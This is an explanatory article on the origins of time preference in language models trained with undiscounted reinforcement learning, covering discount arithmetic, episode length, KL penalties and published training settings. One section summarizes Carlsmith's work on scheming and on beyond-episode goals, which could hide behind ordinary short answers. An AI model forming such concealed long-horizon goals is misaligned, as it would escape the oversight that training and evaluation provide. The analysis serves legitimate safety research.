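# Where time preference comes from in language models fine-tuned with undiscounted reinforcement learning

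## Discounting, episodes and three meanings of patience

Time preference is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when it arrives. Economists measure it in people by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores for what it did, engineers usually set it by hand as a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor (γ). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less and pushes the agent to hurry.

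Nearly all published recipes for training large language models with reinforcement learning set γ to 1, which removes the discount, but the trained models still behave as if time mattered. Some stop work early and others carry on long after they have an answer. They also choose between sums of money at different dates. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 at once and another sum one to 60 months later. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which researchers also tend to find in people. If a model's training contains no discount, its patience or impatience must come from something else.

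### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a huge and varied body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning typically comes last. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the token choices that led to high scores.

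Researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models by treating text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's choice of token.

An episode is one unit of training, which starts with the prompt and ends when the grader scores the output. For a single answer, the output ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length. For an agent that searches the web or repairs code, one episode can include many turns. Yang and colleagues point out that in a game, the environment normally determines when the episode ends, whereas a language model largely determines this itself by emitting the end marker.

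The score is usually a terminal reward, a single number given only at the end. It might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a rating from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Many recipes also add a KL penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A large β mostly preserves behavior from the earlier training stages, and reducing β lets the reward change that behavior more.

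One thing that can survive is a persona, the character a model enacts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe that predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some grasp of the people in it. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how fully this explains assistant behaviour.

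### The arithmetic of discounting

Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected return, the sum of all rewards still to come, each shrunk according to its delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … + γ^{T−t−1}R_T

Here t is the current step, T is the last step of the episode and R is the reward at each step. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, and every reward counts in full, however late, when γ = 1.

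A common rule of thumb is that a discount factor of γ gives an agent a horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. This is because a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of exactly 1/(1−γ), the same total as collecting that many rewards in full and then nothing. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026), a paper on engine control, gives the standard example of γ = 0.99, which makes an agent take about 100 future steps into account. The weight on rewards falls gradually, so rewards beyond the horizon still count, as the following values show.

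| γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Value kept after 100 steps | Value kept after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) calculated the 0.00004 figure in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, for simulated robots whose tasks ran for up to 2,000 steps. They argued that a discount of this size often makes agents short-sighted about rewards worth waiting for.

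When a language model receives only a terminal reward, the sum has one term, so the return from the first token of a T-token response is γ^{T−1} times the final score. If γ were 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens would have a return of 0.61 and one of 2,000 tokens a return of 0.14. Training would then favour the short route unless the long one was about four and a half times as likely to be right. This is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the discount factor in text generation as determining the preference for concise responses. At γ = 1 both answers have a return of 1, so training favours the route more likely to be right, however small the difference. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which has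 no incentive to arrive sooner without a discount.

One reason to discount rewards is to keep their sum finite. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but so does an agent that earns 1 at every tenth step, so their returns don't show that the first is doing better. Using episodes that end avoids this problem. Lee and Ryu (2025) observe in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that current training of language models assigns a finite reward once, at the end, so the total is finite.

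That makes the objective well defined at γ = 1, but it does not make learning easy. Li and colleagues found that PPO, a standard algorithm, performed worse on their robot tasks without discounting, because returns over long stretches vary so much between attempts. Engineers often discount for stability even when they care equally about early and late rewards, so a γ below 1 is poor evidence of what a system's designers value.

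The discount factor γ applies per step, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that it belongs to the objective and should not be confused with the physical interval between samples. An engineer can convert between steps and physical time. If an engine controller acts every 10 units of time and should look 100 units ahead, γ is 1 − 10/100, or 0.9. Text allows no such conversion, because a sentence about next Tuesday and a sentence about the year 2090 take up roughly the same number of tokens. Even a steep discount during training would therefore affect the sentence's length but not directly affect the date in it.

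### What "patience" can mean

Three different properties of a model go by the name of patience, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Length preference within an episode is how many tokens or turns a model uses before it finishes a task. This is the property that a per-token discount would affect.

Stated time preference is how a model chooses between outcomes that a text describes as arriving at different dates, such as $750 today or $1,000 in a month. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of each option as its reward times a weight that depends on the delay, which the experimenter has to find. For people, value is usually calculated with the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D the delay in days and k the discount rate. A higher k means less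 patience. At k = 0.013, roughly the human figure that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare their models with, $1,000 due in 30 days is worth about $719 today, so the person takes the $750.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its steepness. If both payments come a year later, the same formula values the $750 at about $131 and the $1,000 at about $163, so the same person now prefers to wait. The constant-factor discounting used in reinforcement learning cannot produce this reversal, because a month's delay always reduces value by the same proportion, whenever it occurs.

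A model's goal horizon is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. A gardener who spends three hours planting an oak has a horizon of decades. In the safety literature, the important threshold is the end of the episode. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), defines the incentivized episode as the span over which training actually penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. This span may differ from the unit that engineers call an episode. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes, and it learns to want gold coins over all time. This thought experiment shows that such a goal is possible, but not how often one arises.

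These properties can occur in any combination. The student who checks his answers until the bell may spend his prize money the same evening. A coding agent could run tests for thousands of steps, choose the $750 today on a questionnaire, and have no goal that extends past a passing test suite. A financial chatbot might advise a client, in one curt sentence, to leave her savings alone for thirty years. The case that worries Carlsmith would combine short answers and unremarkable choices about money with a goal that lies years away. Long answers are therefore no reason to expect a model to wait for the $1,000, and neither behavior reveals much about the model's goals.

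### Where it could come from

With the discount gone, three candidates remain, and each makes predictions that experiments could check.

One possible source is episode design: where a run begins and ends, how long it may last, and whether anything carries over to the next run. If this is the source, models trained on longer episodes should work for longer and aim at later outcomes, and changing the maximum length should change both. Carlsmith thinks that episode length affects the chance of beyond-episode goals, but he distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to deliberately produce a model that pursues distant results. Episode design predicts little about choices between money now and money later, because any effect would have to generalize from the training tasks to a quite different kind of question.

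Time preference could also come from pretraining and persona. Human writing is full of people who want things now, regret it, save for their children or plan their estates, and a model that has learned to imitate such people could adopt their attitudes to time. If so, its stated time preference should look human, including the hyperbolic shape and the reversals that go with it. The preference should be measurable before reinforcement learning begins, and it should shift when a prompt replaces a cautious pension adviser with a gambler. Goals that extend beyond the task could arise the same way, since most people and fictional characters have them. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange consistent with this idea, in which a chat model was asked how it had arrived at its now-or-later answers and replied that they rested on "a model of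 common human decision-making". This is weak evidence, because a model trained on economics textbooks could generate that explanation whatever had caused its answers.

The remaining candidate is reward structure, meaning how the score depends on what happens inside the episode. A designer can reintroduce impatience without changing γ. In one of the robot tasks of Li and colleagues, the undiscounted return for visiting all 15 target zones is 15 points plus 0.01 for every step left on the clock. A robot that finishes with 1,000 steps left scores 25, and one that finishes with 200 left scores 17, so finishing sooner raises the return even though the discount factor is 1. Penalties on long responses have the same effect on a language model, while a grader that gives thorough answers higher scores would have the opposite effect. If reward structure is the source, response length should move quickly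 in whichever direction raises the score. Stated time preference should move only where graders reward a certain kind of answer, such as prudent advice about savings.

These candidates partly overlap. A token limit that gives zero reward to any longer response is part of both the episode and the reward. The KL penalty is formally a term in the training objective, but it preserves whatever pretraining and earlier fine-tuning left behind. A human-looking discount curve in a finished model could therefore come from the pretraining text and survive because β was large enough.

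## What published training recipes set

Training papers usually list their settings in an appendix, so for many models readers can look up the discount, episode length, reward timing and KL penalty weight. The discount hardly varies between recipes, but episodes have grown from a few dozen tokens in 2019 to tens of thousands in some 2026 recipes. Some recent recipes also omit the KL penalty.

### One prompt, one reply

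The pattern goes back to OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, showed it 32 to 64 tokens from a book and trained it to write the next 24 in a given style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. A reward model, trained on human comparisons, scored the finished passage. Training ran for two million of these tiny episodes with γ = 1. The reward for answering prompt x with text y was

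R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the trained model's probability of producing the text, and ρ is the reference model's. If β is 0.05, a text that training has made a thousand times as likely loses about 0.35 from its score.

The raters judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also kept the model close to the kind of writing that the reward model scored reliably. Some runs held β fixed, while in others a controller raised it by at most 2% per update when the model had drifted further than a chosen target, and lowered it when the model had drifted less.

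*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended the design to general requests. A version of GPT-3 received a customer's prompt and wrote one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The researchers describe this as a bandit environment, one with a single choice and an immediate payoff, so there is no later reward to discount. They applied the KL penalty at each token, relative to the supervised fine-tuned model. Without a discount, these penalties add up to the same log ratio as in the 2019 formula.

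In that paper's training objective, γ is the weight on an extra term that keeps training the model to predict ordinary text. For some of the models γ is 0, which switches the term off. This is easy to misread because γ usually denotes the discount factor, and a discount factor of 0 would mean that only the next reward counts.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a discount factor of 1 and a KL weight of 0.001. The prompt could contain several turns of conversation, but training covered only the next reply. The model's score therefore did not depend on what the user wrote back or whether the conversation later went well. The researchers planned to train on several turns in future work, which would require a second model to play the human.

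Recipes for chat models changed little over the next few years. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) capped responses at 128 tokens, with γ = 1 and a KL weight of 0.05. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) allowed 1,024 tokens and used the same KL weight, but lowered it to 0.0325 for its largest reward models because a better reward model's errors are harder to exploit during training. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a general software framework for this kind of training, uses the same scheme as InstructGPT, in which the episode ends when the response is scored and each token receives a KL penalty.

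The β weights are hard to compare across papers because their reward scales differ. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1, while the 2023 recipe did not rescale its scores. A β of 0.05 in one paper and 0.001 in another therefore does not mean that the first model was constrained fifty times more strongly to stay close to its reference model.

Researchers set γ to 1 partly out of habit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) lists γ = 1.0 and β = 0.05 for a model with about a billion parameters, and its researchers explain that they mostly used standard, readily available settings. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values.

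### Longer episodes, looser ties

The common description of reinforcement learning for language models, short episodes plus a KL penalty, fits the chat recipes well but is a poor fit for much of the agent research published since 2025. These agents search, click, run code and read the results before they continue.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, trained agents in two text simulations, one of household chores and one of science experiments, where a task can take more than 30 turns. The only reward comes on the last turn, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the discount factor is 1. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the same arrangement for longer runs. Their search agent had up to 20 turns and 32,768 tokens of response, and their office-automation agent up to 50 turns and 64,000 tokens. The only reward falls on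 the last token the agent writes in the run.

Reward timing varies more than these two examples suggest. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on an online shopping task and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. In Sokoban, the agent gets a small penalty for each move and the main reward only at the end. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of training environments. Some last more than 100 turns, and several of the games give a reward at every turn.

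The KL penalty has also become less common. Ren and colleagues leave it out of both the reward and their stated loss function. Li and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 in their main runs with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt, and then tried removing it. They reasoned that a model that thinks at length drifts far from its reference model, so pulling it back might restrict learning too much, and they cited DAPO, an open recipe for reasoning models, in support. Removing the penalty made little difference, and training collapsed either way.

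| Recipe | γ | Episode | Reward timing | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 1 | 24 tokens in the style tasks | End of text | Fixed, or adjusted to a target |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | No role in a bandit | One response | End of response | β, charged at each token |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 1 | One response | End of response | 0.001 |
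| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 1 | Up to 128 tokens | End of response | 0.05 |
| Li and colleagues, *Turn-PPO* | 0.99 per turn | Up to 10 actions when shopping | End, plus a cost per move in Sokoban | 0.001 in the GRPO runs |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | 30 turns or more | Last turn | None in the stated objective |
| Ren and colleagues | 1 | Up to 50 turns and 64,000 tokens | Last token of the run | None in the reward or stated loss |

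The newer recipes bear on two possible sources of time preference: short training episodes and attitudes retained from pretraining. If short episodes make a model focus on the near term, agents trained on 50-turn episodes should differ from the chat models of 2022, although even a 50-turn episode covers a single task and ends with its score. Removing the KL penalty weakens one explanation of how attitudes from pretraining survive, but it does not erase those attitudes, because a model trained to search the web may never receive a reward that pushes against its views on saving. Two recipes from 2025, including *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, still list the penalty at 0.05.

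The same letter can stand for different quantities in these papers, so the tables of settings are easy to misread without the formulas. Xu and colleagues also use γ for the speed at which one of their stabilizing terms fades over training. Ren and colleagues set β = 1, but their β is the strength of a correction to the credit of individual tokens, not of a KL penalty.

### Token steps and turn steps

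A discount applies once per step, and researchers disagree about what a step is. Liu and colleagues distinguish three conventions. A step can be a single token, which makes episodes thousands of steps long. It can be a complete response, meaning everything the model writes before the user or a tool replies, which most papers on agents call a turn. It can also be the entire interaction, including all its turns.

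This last convention explains why many recipes have no discount, though researchers may not have deliberately chosen to omit it. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. When researchers apply GRPO to an agent with many turns, they usually treat the whole run as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve a problem quickly.

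When γ = 1, the objective is the same whether a step is a token or a turn, because each reward is multiplied by 1 however many steps come before it. Ren and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same return, provided that the rewards and stopping rules are the same.

When the discount factor is below 1, it matters whether it applies per turn or per token. Li and colleagues' shopping agent has to buy a product within 10 actions, and one of their prompts limits each response to 300 tokens, so a full run could contain 3,000 tokens of the agent's own text. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the reward for a purchase on the tenth turn is worth 91% of its full value at the first turn. With 0.99 per token, it would be worth less than a trillionth of its full value at the first token. Matching the per-turn discount would require a per-token factor of about 0.99997.

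This is why Li and colleagues insist that γ must stay at 1.0 when each step is a token. They argue that even a small reduction leaves the early tokens of a long run with almost no training signal, and that training then diverges. When each step is a turn, there is room to adjust γ.

The unit of discounting also determines which kind of speed is rewarded. A per-turn discount reduces the value of a reward that comes after a tenth search, but not of one delayed by 5,000 tokens of thinking before the first search. A per-token discount reduces both. Neither takes elapsed time into account. In the runs of Ren and colleagues, tool output enters the agent's context but does not count as its action, so a program that takes six hours to finish adds no more steps than one that takes a second. An agent could learn to use fewer tokens or turns and still have no incentive to shorten its user's wait.

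### A decay that is not a discount

Tables of settings often contain another number slightly below 1, written λ, which looks like a discount and has a different job. PPO trains a critic alongside the language model, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. The algorithm uses changes in that prediction to assign credit to each step:

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, where δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

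V_t is the critic's prediction at step t, r_t is the reward there, and A_t is the credit that the step receives. δ_t measures how much better or worse the outcome looks after the step than before it, and λ controls how much later values of δ count towards the credit for earlier steps. Ren and colleagues set λ to 0.8 between turns and 0.95 between tokens within a turn. The 1/(1−λ) rule works here as it does for a discount, so credit reaches back about five turns, or about twenty tokens within a turn.

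A recipe with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 is undiscounted because the return does not contain λ. A success on turn 50 is worth as much as one on turn 2. If the critic's predictions were perfect, actions would receive the right credit on average for any λ. But real critics make errors, and Ren and colleagues construct an example in which those errors push the model towards the action with the lower reward. A λ below 1 can therefore distort what a model learns, and in a particular run the distortion might favour early stopping.

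### Recipes with γ below 1

A few recipes do discount. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) lists γ = 0.98, λ = 0.95 and a KL weight of 0.05, and includes a comparison run at γ = 1 on Google's Gemma 2. If the discount applies to each token, as is usual with PPO, the horizon is 50 tokens, and the first token of a 500-token answer has a return of about 0.00004 times the final score. This discount is steep for a language model and seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' rule that token-level training must keep γ at 1.0. But the self-feedback paper used maths questions that a model answers in a single response, while Li and colleagues had long runs with many turns in mind.

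Li and colleagues settled on γ = 0.99 per turn and λ = 0.9 for their proposed version of PPO. Liu and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with several per-turn discount factors on a game where the agent guesses a number between 1 and 50. They wanted an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, would accept any discount factor.

Yang and colleagues consider setting γ below 1 a simple and largely untried way to control response length. Researchers keep γ at 1 for equally practical reasons: the sum of rewards is finite without a discount, early tokens would lose their signal with one, or the algorithm has no place for one. None of these reasons is a view about how patient a model should be, so γ = 1 is as little evidence of what the designers want as γ = 0.99 is in robotics.

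### From settings to behavior

All these values come from developers who chose to publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such details in 2019 and 2022, but leading laboratories do not publish them for their current models. The agent recipes of 2025 and 2026 are mostly for open models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. It is reasonable to guess that larger laboratories also train without a discount, because researchers have explored few alternatives. Their episode lengths and whether they still use a KL penalty are much harder to guess, because published practice on both has changed so much.

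Even a full list of settings leaves out much of what shapes a model. Ren and colleagues give their learning rates, turn limits and token limits. But the training tasks for two of their three agents are proprietary and they cannot disclose the details, so readers know when those agents were rewarded but not exactly what for.

The value of γ alone doesn't determine how a model will behave, because the rest of the setup can still teach it to hurry. Li and colleagues' GRPO runs had no discount in effect, but one of their shopping prompts told the agent to just buy the first product it saw on the page if it had fewer than three actions left.

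## What an undiscounted objective fixes and what it leaves open

With γ = 1 and a single score at the end, the training objective can be solved on paper. The solution shows exactly how training treats a long answer and a short one with the same score, but it leaves open how the model should compare a payment today with one next year.

### Every token has the same return

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the usual setup as an undiscounted decision process with one token per step. The reward r_t is zero at every step except the one where the model emits the end marker, and there it equals R, the score for the whole response. After the end marker, the process stays in a state that pays nothing. For a response of T tokens, the return from token t is therefore

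G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T = 0 + 0 + … + R = R

for every t from 1 to T. The first word of a 4,000-token proof has the same return as its last word, and the same as any word of a 40-token proof with the same score. The objective is the average score over everything the model might write, and length does not appear in it.

Tokens with equal returns can still differ in credit. A token's credit, or advantage, is the difference it makes to the expected score. Suppose 60% of the continuations of a half-written solution reach the right answer, and 80% do once the model has added a certain equation. The equation has an advantage of 0.2, whether ten or ten thousand tokens remain. The same applies to the end marker, so if stopping and continuing lead to the same expected score, the objective favors neither. A model that has found the answer can use another 3,000 tokens to recheck it without lowering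 its expected score, provided it does not change a right answer to a wrong one.

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist and a commenter disagreed about whether a "horizon" means anything in this setting. They were discussing nostalgebraist's forum post *on learning to summarize*, about OpenAI's work on training models to write summaries. nostalgebraist claimed that this training has no horizon as such, because all episodes have a fixed duration and the only reward comes at the end. The commenter objected that the algorithm still had to assign credit over a number of steps, namely the length of the text. nostalgebraist replied that a horizon or discount factor can stay in the formula, but there is no reason to make the horizon shorter than the episode. With a horizon of one step and no other change, training would produce a model that writes exactly like the original model until its last token,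 which would get all the credit for the score.

If the reward comes only at the end and every response has T tokens, a discount multiplies every score by the same γ^{T−1} and cannot change which response is best. In practice T varies, so a discount favours shorter responses. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) calls γ irrelevant because only the final sequence earns a reward, but that is true only if γ is 1 or all the responses are equally long.

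Even at γ = 1, training can favour one length over another for reasons outside this derivation. Developers cap the length of responses, and if a truncated answer scores zero, continuing to write near the cap risks losing the reward. The algorithm can also treat lengths unequally. The original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Per token, a 100-token response is therefore encouraged ten times as strongly as a 1,000-token one when both are correct, and discouraged ten times as strongly when both are wrong. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that this way of spreading credit is the main reason responses grow during training. DeepSeek had attributed the growth to its model learning to reflect and check its work.

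*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that several implementations leave the final score undiscounted but set γ slightly below 1 in the formula that assigns credit to tokens, to reduce noise on long sequences. When scores are positive, continuing is then worth slightly less in this formula than the score the critic predicts, while stopping is worth the full score. This can nudge a model towards stopping early even when the stated return has no discount.

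### The pull of the reference model

Where the score leaves the model free, a KL penalty decides the matter. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a short formula for the policy that maximizes the objective with the penalty included. Training tries to maximize the average of the same penalized score that Ziegler and colleagues used, written here with π₀ for the reference model:

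r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The score r can also be written as β log exp(r/β), which lets the two terms combine into one logarithm:

−β log [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The expression under π(y|x) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the whole objective becomes

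β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the score as the evidence, so two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

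Suppose that a prompt offers a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later, and the reference model answers "later" 70% of the time and "sooner" 30%. If the grader gives both answers the same score, both get the same exponential factor, which cancels. The trained model still answers "later" 70% of the time. Now suppose that the grader scores "sooner" 0.1 higher and β is 0.05. "Sooner" gains a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), about 7.39, and

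π*("later") = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 7.39) ≈ 0.24

The same calculation for other values gives the following shares of "later" answers.

| Extra score for "sooner" | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 69.6% | 65.6% | 46.2% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 24.0% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.05, scoring "sooner" 0.042 higher produces an even split, while scoring "later" 0.1 higher instead would raise its share to about 95%. A slight preference among graders for financial prudence could therefore make a model look much more patient, even though the recipe has no discount and nobody intended the change.

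The effect of a given β also depends on how good the reference model is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works this out for graders that score each answer 1 or 0. For 90% of answers to be correct at the optimum, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

Because the penalty applies at every token, it can look like a tax on length. But the charge for a token is negative whenever the trained model gives that token a lower probability than the reference model did. Over a whole response the charges add up to β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and inserting the optimum gives

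β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z

At the optimum, the total penalty on an answer to a given prompt depends only on its score, so two answers with the same score incur the same penalty even if one has 50 tokens and the other 5,000. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's length preference among equally scored answers. If the reference model solves a problem briefly 30% of the time, solves it at length 20% of the time and otherwise fails, then at the optimum 60% of the correct answers are brief and 40% are long, the same ratio as in the reference model.

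Before training reaches the optimum, the penalty can discourage long responses. A partly trained model may have drifted slightly on tokens that don't affect the score, and a longer response accumulates more of this drift. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a response of 100 tokens and 1.0 for one of 2,000 tokens, which equals the reward for a correct answer. The penalty would then favour short responses until training had removed the drift.

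### Token time and calendar time

The discount factor γ counts tokens or turns, not days. Take a training prompt that offers "$100 now" or "$120 in a year", and suppose that each reply is T tokens long. With a discount per token, the returns at the first token are

"$100 now": γ^{T−1} × r_now

"$120 in a year": γ^{T−1} × r_year

Here r_now and r_year are the grader's scores for the two replies, not the sums of money. The same factor multiplies both scores, so the reply with the higher score has the higher return for any γ above 0. The year between the payments does not affect either return because that year does not pass during the episode.

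The hyperbolic formula for human choices does include the year: at k = 0.013, the $120 is worth only about $21 today.

When there is also a KL penalty, a discount shrinks the final score relative to penalties applied early in the response. Suppose a reply has ten tokens, the first token settles the choice, and γ is 0.99. In the earlier example, the extra 0.1 for "sooner" then counts for only 0.091 at the first token, so the share of "later" answers falls to 27% rather than 24%. The discount has only weakened the grader's influence, though the result may look like added patience. If the grader had favoured "later", the same discount would have slightly reduced the share of "later" answers.

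The replies may also differ in length. If "$100 now" is two tokens shorter than the alternative, a γ of 0.99 gives it an advantage of about 2%. The advantage disappears if the model answers with just the letter A or B, and it reverses if the immediate option is the longer one. This is a preference for shorter replies within an episode, even though it shows up in answers about money.

A discount could still affect stated time preference through generalization. In some training environments, an agent has to wait for rewards. Suppose a game pays 1 point on the second turn or 3 points on the twentieth. At γ = 0.9 per turn, 3 points that arrive 18 turns later are worth about 0.45, so the best policy takes the 1 point. At γ = 1, the best policy waits. Thousands of such games might teach a model to take the earlier reward or wait for the larger one, depending on γ, and the habit might carry over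 to written questions about savings. But the objective does not require this, because it has no term that relates turns in a game to the lengths of time mentioned in those questions.

### Where the formula stops applying

The objective is an average over training prompts, so a prompt that never appears in training doesn't affect it. Suppose developers train a model only to repair code. The grader never scores an answer about money, and the KL penalty covers only responses to coding prompts, so neither keeps the share for "later" at 70%. Training changes weights that the model also uses to answer questions about money, so the share could move in either direction. This is probably common, since few published training tasks ask about payments at different dates.

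A trained model may also fall short of the optimum on the prompts it did see. Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to produce π*. Dymetman gives an example with a toy model that writes three symbols from an alphabet of three. The grader accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, which nine of the 27 sequences do. The model generates the last symbol without access to the first, so it cannot produce all nine in their original proportions. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence.

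Any ordinary language model can represent a 70–30 split between two short replies, so a limit of this kind is unlikely to distort a simple choice about money, but the path of training still can. Dymetman also tried a version of the toy model that could represent the optimum, and for small β it collapsed too, because early updates pushed it so strongly towards accepted sequences.

### Training without a KL penalty

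Several newer agent recipes omit the penalty, so nothing in their objective ties the model to its starting point. If scores are 1 or 0, as Dymetman observes, every policy that is always correct has the same expected score. A model that repeats one memorized answer scores as well as one that keeps all of the original model's variety. If "sooner" and "later" both score 1, any split between them is optimal, and the algorithm determines which split training reaches.

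In the simplest case, all responses to a prompt get the same score. GRPO compares each score with its group's average, so the prompt causes no update, and the share of "later" answers stays at 70% unless training on other prompts changes it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim more generally in *RL's Razor* that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, with different settings on maths problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used GRPO with a right-or-wrong score and a KL weight of zero. They then tested the models on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and coding. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other results almost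 unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only with a loss of older abilities, which was sharpest when the new task was maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written. It mostly shifts probability among responses the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would rarely have written. To test this explanation, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two learned from the model's own responses and two from outside text, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model whether or not they used wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the better retention to on-policy data rather than a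 KL penalty. In its experiments, a single batch of text from the initial model was not enough, but text newly generated each epoch could substantially reduce forgetting.

Forgetting appears to depend more on a model's distance from the original than on the choice of algorithm. In a small image-classification experiment that Shenfeld and colleagues could run to completion, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. For the image experiment, they also calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the original network's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

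They also prove a theorem for right-or-wrong scores. It treats training as a repeated procedure that keeps only the current model's correct responses and then fits the model to them. If every fit is accurate enough and the set of possible policies has a suitable mathematical form, the procedure converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have that form. Real training also takes small gradient steps rather than completing a fit in each round.

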